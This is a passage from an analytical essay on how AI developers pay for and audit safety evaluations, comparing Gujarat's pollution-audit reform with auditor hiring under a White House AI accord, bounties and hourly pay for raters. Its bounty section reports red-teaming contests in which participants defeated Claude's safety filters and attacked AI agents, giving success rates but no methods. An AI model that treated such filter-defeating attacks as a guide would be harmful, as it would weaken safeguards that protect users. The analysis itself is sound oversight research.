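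Carelessness alone can't explain the errors under the old system. For particles in smoke, 73% of auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. When the colleges remeasured, only 19% of readings fell in that range. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.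 The dirtiest plants cut pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Few plants moved from above the limit to below it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But auditors had already been reporting more pollution in the first year, when they all earned the same fee regardless of accuracy. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

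### Can anyone remeasure a model's failures?

An AI developer that buys an evaluation is in much the same position as a plant in the old system. It chooses and pays the tester, and it can hire someone else next time. Vendors also compete on price, and the winning bid may not cover the cost of careful work.

A client could copy the rechecks cheaply if failures are common. Suppose a first team works quickly, finds half of all failures, and reviews 1,000 answers, 100 of which are failures. A second team carefully rereads a random 200 of those answers, including about 20 failures, which takes 20 hours and costs $300 at $15 an hour. If the two teams' mistakes are unrelated, the second team will report about nine failures that the first team missed and miss about one that the first team reported. A split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if both teams were equally good.

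If only 2% of answers are failures, 200 rechecks will include about four failures. The expected split is then two to nothing, which could easily be chance. The client would need to recheck 1,000 answers to expect a nine-to-one split again. Gujarat's inspectors did not have this problem, because more than 40% of readings at plants in the old system were over the limit.

A model's answers are easier to recheck than a plant's emissions because the client can save an answer and show the second team exactly what the first team saw, whereas emissions may change in ten days. But a laboratory can compare an emissions reading with a regulatory limit, and clients have no such measure of whether a chatbot's reply to a depressed user is appropriate. Even psychiatrists could not agree reliably on such replies, as described earlier, so paying evaluators to match a second team would reward guesswork.

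Rechecks therefore work best for failures that a qualified person can confirm, such as a wrong dose or a clear breach of a written rule. They also work best when evaluators could have found the failure but had a reason not to look for it or report it, as with Gujarat's auditors, who knew how to measure particles. For something like the ginkgo answer, at least the second team needs medical knowledge.

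The regulator in Gujarat also fixed the list of pollutants, so a plant couldn't ask its auditor to ignore one. AI developers usually choose the evaluation prompts, and rechecking the ratings can't reveal a failure that none of them triggered.

### The auditors in the White House accord

Six AI companies are about to hire outside auditors under an arrangement that resembles Gujarat's old system. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator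 then assesses the controls. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies later agreed to. Each company is to hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place by January 31, 2027. An auditor may therefore have to agree to a job before the company has settled the standards for judging it. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

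Each company hires its own auditor, so it presumably also selects and pays them. None of the reported commitments gives these powers to an outside body or limits the company's freedom to dismiss its auditor. Reporting to a board committee gives the auditor some protection from managers who want to launch a model on time. The protection would be stronger if the committee also chose the auditor and had to approve any dismissal, though directors also have reasons to prefer good news about the company.

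*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could accept a narrow assignment and issue a favorable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. It could also assess controls it helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work. Schellman sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from such rules, but the accord does have these gaps.

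Gujarat's auditors had degrees and certificates, but false reports were still common, which suggests that qualifications alone won't prevent them. The independent review that Desai proposes is closer to what worked there, provided that the reviewers examine some of the underlying evidence themselves. In human safety testing, they would reread a random sample of answers as well as confirm that the company has a testing procedure.

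In a closer copy of the Gujarat system, the six companies would pay into a common fund. An outside body would approve a group of auditors and assign them at random for a fixed fee. It would also have someone else recheck part of their work. Fixed-term appointments would stop a company from dismissing an auditor after a bad report.

This would be harder to arrange for AI than for factories. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and each inspection took about a day. Few organizations can test the most advanced models, and some already work for one or more of the six companies. Random assignment could also send an auditor that had just learned one company's secrets to a direct competitor. The companies could reduce this risk by letting auditors work only on their premises, but they would then control what the auditors could see.

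More accurate audits also need consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants that filed audits, so a report of heavy pollution could be very costly. Trump called the AI accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the company's own board decides what to do about it.

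### Paying for each failure found

Developers can avoid relying on a single tester by paying anyone who finds a failure. A bug bounty pays for reports of a particular kind of weakness, either indefinitely or for a limited time. A red-teaming competition gives prizes to the people who break a model most often, fastest or most seriously.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge in which participants tried to get past the filters protecting a version of Claude and obtain answers to forbidden questions at eight levels. Anthropic reported that 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels, including one who found a single approach that worked on every level, and the company paid the winners $55,000 in total. That is about $15 per hour across all participants, close to the median wage in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, but the other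 335 people earned nothing.

The challenge showed that a determined outsider could defeat the filters, which was useful to know, but it didn't measure how often they fail in ordinary use. Four of the 339 participants succeeded, or 1.2%. That isn't the filters' failure rate, because participants differed in skill and effort, and most users never try to break a model.

Counting attacks instead of people doesn't solve this problem. In a 2025 competition run by Gray Swan, participants sent about 1.8 million attacks to 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded, a rate of about 3.3%. That rate depends on how participants behaved. With the same agents, it would have been higher if participants had repeated each successful attack ten times to collect more points, and lower if they had experimented more before each success.

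A fixed set of attacks, like the 1,810 that Gray Swan used to test GPT-6 Astra, is better for comparing models because each model faces the same attacks. Competitions can supply new attacks for such a set as developers train their models to resist the old ones.

Paying per failure also affects which failures people look for. Suppose a client pays $100 for every valid report. Someone who has found one weakness can reword the same request every five minutes and earn $1,200 an hour, while someone who spends 20 hours finding a new weakness earns $5 an hour. The client will receive many versions of the easiest failure and few reports of the hard ones.

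Many programs pay only for the first report of a weakness, or pay more for serious ones. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty for GPT-5, for example, offered $25,000 to the first person who found one approach that worked on all ten of its test questions. Paying only the first finder limits the client's costs, but participants risk working for nothing. If 100 equally skilled people each spend 20 hours on a $25,000 prize that one of them is sure to win, the average return is $12.50 an hour and 99 of them earn nothing. People who need a reliable income will probably choose other work, so most participants will be people who can afford to go unpaid.

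The client must also read the reports that it doesn't pay for. If 50 people report the same weakness and each report takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 12.5 hours. Because the client decides which reports are valid, it saves money whenever it rejects one. Participants risk working for nothing, like the Outlier workers who earned nothing when their attacks failed. A separate judge, or public rules with examples of valid and invalid reports, would make the decision harder to abuse.

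Duplicates do help in estimating how many weaknesses a model has. Suppose two groups search separately and each finds 20 weaknesses, ten of which are the same. The second group has found half of the first group's weaknesses, so it has perhaps found half of all of them, which would mean that the model has about 40. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in this way. The estimate is probably too low for AI models because both groups tend to find the easy weaknesses first. It also counts kinds of weakness and doesn't measure how often users encounter them.

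Bounties are most useful for problems that the client didn't think to test. A pharmacist who enters one could find the ginkgo answer even if nobody at the developer had thought of movement disorders, but only if the bounty's rules cover such answers. Anthropic's challenge and OpenAI's biology bounty both concerned deliberate attempts to get dangerous information, so false advice about a supplement would not have qualified for either.

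### Paying for time and protecting it

Bounties do not suit most evaluation, which is routine judgment of ordinary answers. Several proposals would improve this work by paying evaluators for the time it takes and limiting penalties for working slowly.

In 2022 DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, published guidelines with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups. Under the guidelines, research teams that hire data workers should pay them more than the local living wage, choose people suited to the task and give them tested instructions. They should also run a pilot before the full project and give workers a regular way to communicate with the team.

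These rules would prevent several problems described earlier. Before anyone sets a three-minute limit, a pilot can show that a medical answer takes ten minutes to check. Choosing suitable workers would keep chemotherapy questions away from people who know nothing about cancer. However, it is unclear whether the guidelines protect the raters Google hires through GlobalLogic, and the raters' accounts suggest that practice on those projects was very different.

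An hourly rate offers little security if the client can later refuse to pay. Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Its standards for online work require platforms to pay for all completed work, at no less than the local minimum wage. A platform that met them could not withhold three days' earnings from an evaluator for an unspecified breach of policy, as Outlier allegedly did. But Fairwork doesn't measure the accuracy of evaluators' ratings, so a company could score highly even if its evaluators missed half of the failures.

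Unions have focused more on the pace of work. The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, founded in 2025, has called for an end to unrealistic quotas and for limits on daily exposure to traumatic material. In safety testing, a rule letting evaluators stop the timer to look something up would probably improve accuracy more than slightly raising the standard time limit, because some answers take much longer to check than others.

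Better conditions are worth having even if accuracy doesn't change. But there appears to be no published trial showing that the DeepMind guidelines, a higher Fairwork score or a union agreement on quotas increased the share of failures that evaluators caught. The evidence for the individual measures is indirect. For instance, clear rules helped people judge building entrances, and people with enough time judged information better than those in a hurry.

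The evidence on guaranteed pay is mixed. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, people who were sure of their base pay found fewer spelling errors. In Hettiachchi and colleagues', people did worse when the pay for extra work was uncertain. Both results make sense if workers do extra work only when they expect to be paid for it, and ease off when the quality of their work has no consequences for them. A sensible contract would therefore guarantee payment for the hours worked and make future assignments depend on a detection rate measured over many checks.

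The results from Gujarat's first year support the same conclusion. Auditors received a flat fee that didn't depend on what they found, and they knew that someone might remeasure their readings. They reported more pollution than auditors in the old system. The fee was also nearly twice what plants usually paid, but for most auditors the extra money mainly helped cover the cost of doing the work properly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than usual.

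A client could test protected pay by randomly giving half of its evaluators guaranteed hourly pay with no task timer, leaving the others on the usual terms, and hiding the same known failures in both groups' work. It would need about 350 verdicts on known failures from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share caught. If one answer in ten is a known failure and each review takes six minutes, each group would need 350 hours of work, which costs $5,250 at $15 an hour. The sample would have to be somewhat larger because verdicts from the same person tend to be similar, but a large developer could easily afford it.

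### Choosing a contract for the failure

The designs cost different amounts and find different failures, so a client has no reason to use the same one for everything.

| Design | Main costs | Who can influence the result | Who sees confidential material | Failures it finds best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | Audit fee | The developer, through the scope and renewal of the contract | One outside firm | Missing or broken controls |
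| Randomly assigned auditor with rechecks | Higher fee and repeated testing | Whoever runs the fund and approves auditors | Several firms | Known kinds of failure that testers skip or conceal |
| Bounty or competition | Prizes and sorting of reports | The client, which decides what is valid | Possibly hundreds of participants | New ways around safeguards |
| Guaranteed hourly pay | More paid time per answer | The client and the vendor's supervisors | The usual evaluators | Failures that take time to check |

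Random assignment offers the most independence, but only if developers don't control the body that assigns auditors. It is hard to justify for a small weekly test, where setting up the fund could cost more than the ratings. It makes more sense before a major model release, when a bad result could delay the launch and the developer has a stronger reason to want a lenient tester.

Confidentiality limits bounties more than the other designs. A developer cannot easily let hundreds of strangers test an unreleased model or read conversations from real users. It can invite a smaller group and require NDAs, as OpenAI did for the biology bounty, but this excludes some of the outsiders who make a bounty useful and prevents participants from publishing what they find. Whistleblower protection would still matter for a participant whose report the company ignored.

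Guaranteed hourly pay does not make a tester independent. A vendor can pay its evaluators well, give them all the time they need and still remove their reports before the client sees them. Someone outside the vendor would catch this by rechecking answers, unless the vendor chooses which ones to recheck.

A client can also use several designs in turn. Suppose a pharmacist reports the ginkgo answer through a bounty that covers medical advice. The client now knows that the model can make this mistake, but not how often. To find out, the client writes 300 questions that patients might ask about supplements and movement disorders, and pays nurses $60 an hour to judge the model's answers without a timer. At six minutes each, this takes 30 hours and costs $1,800. The client then picks 60 answers at random and has a neurologist who doesn't work for the vendor judge them without seeing the nurses'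 verdicts.
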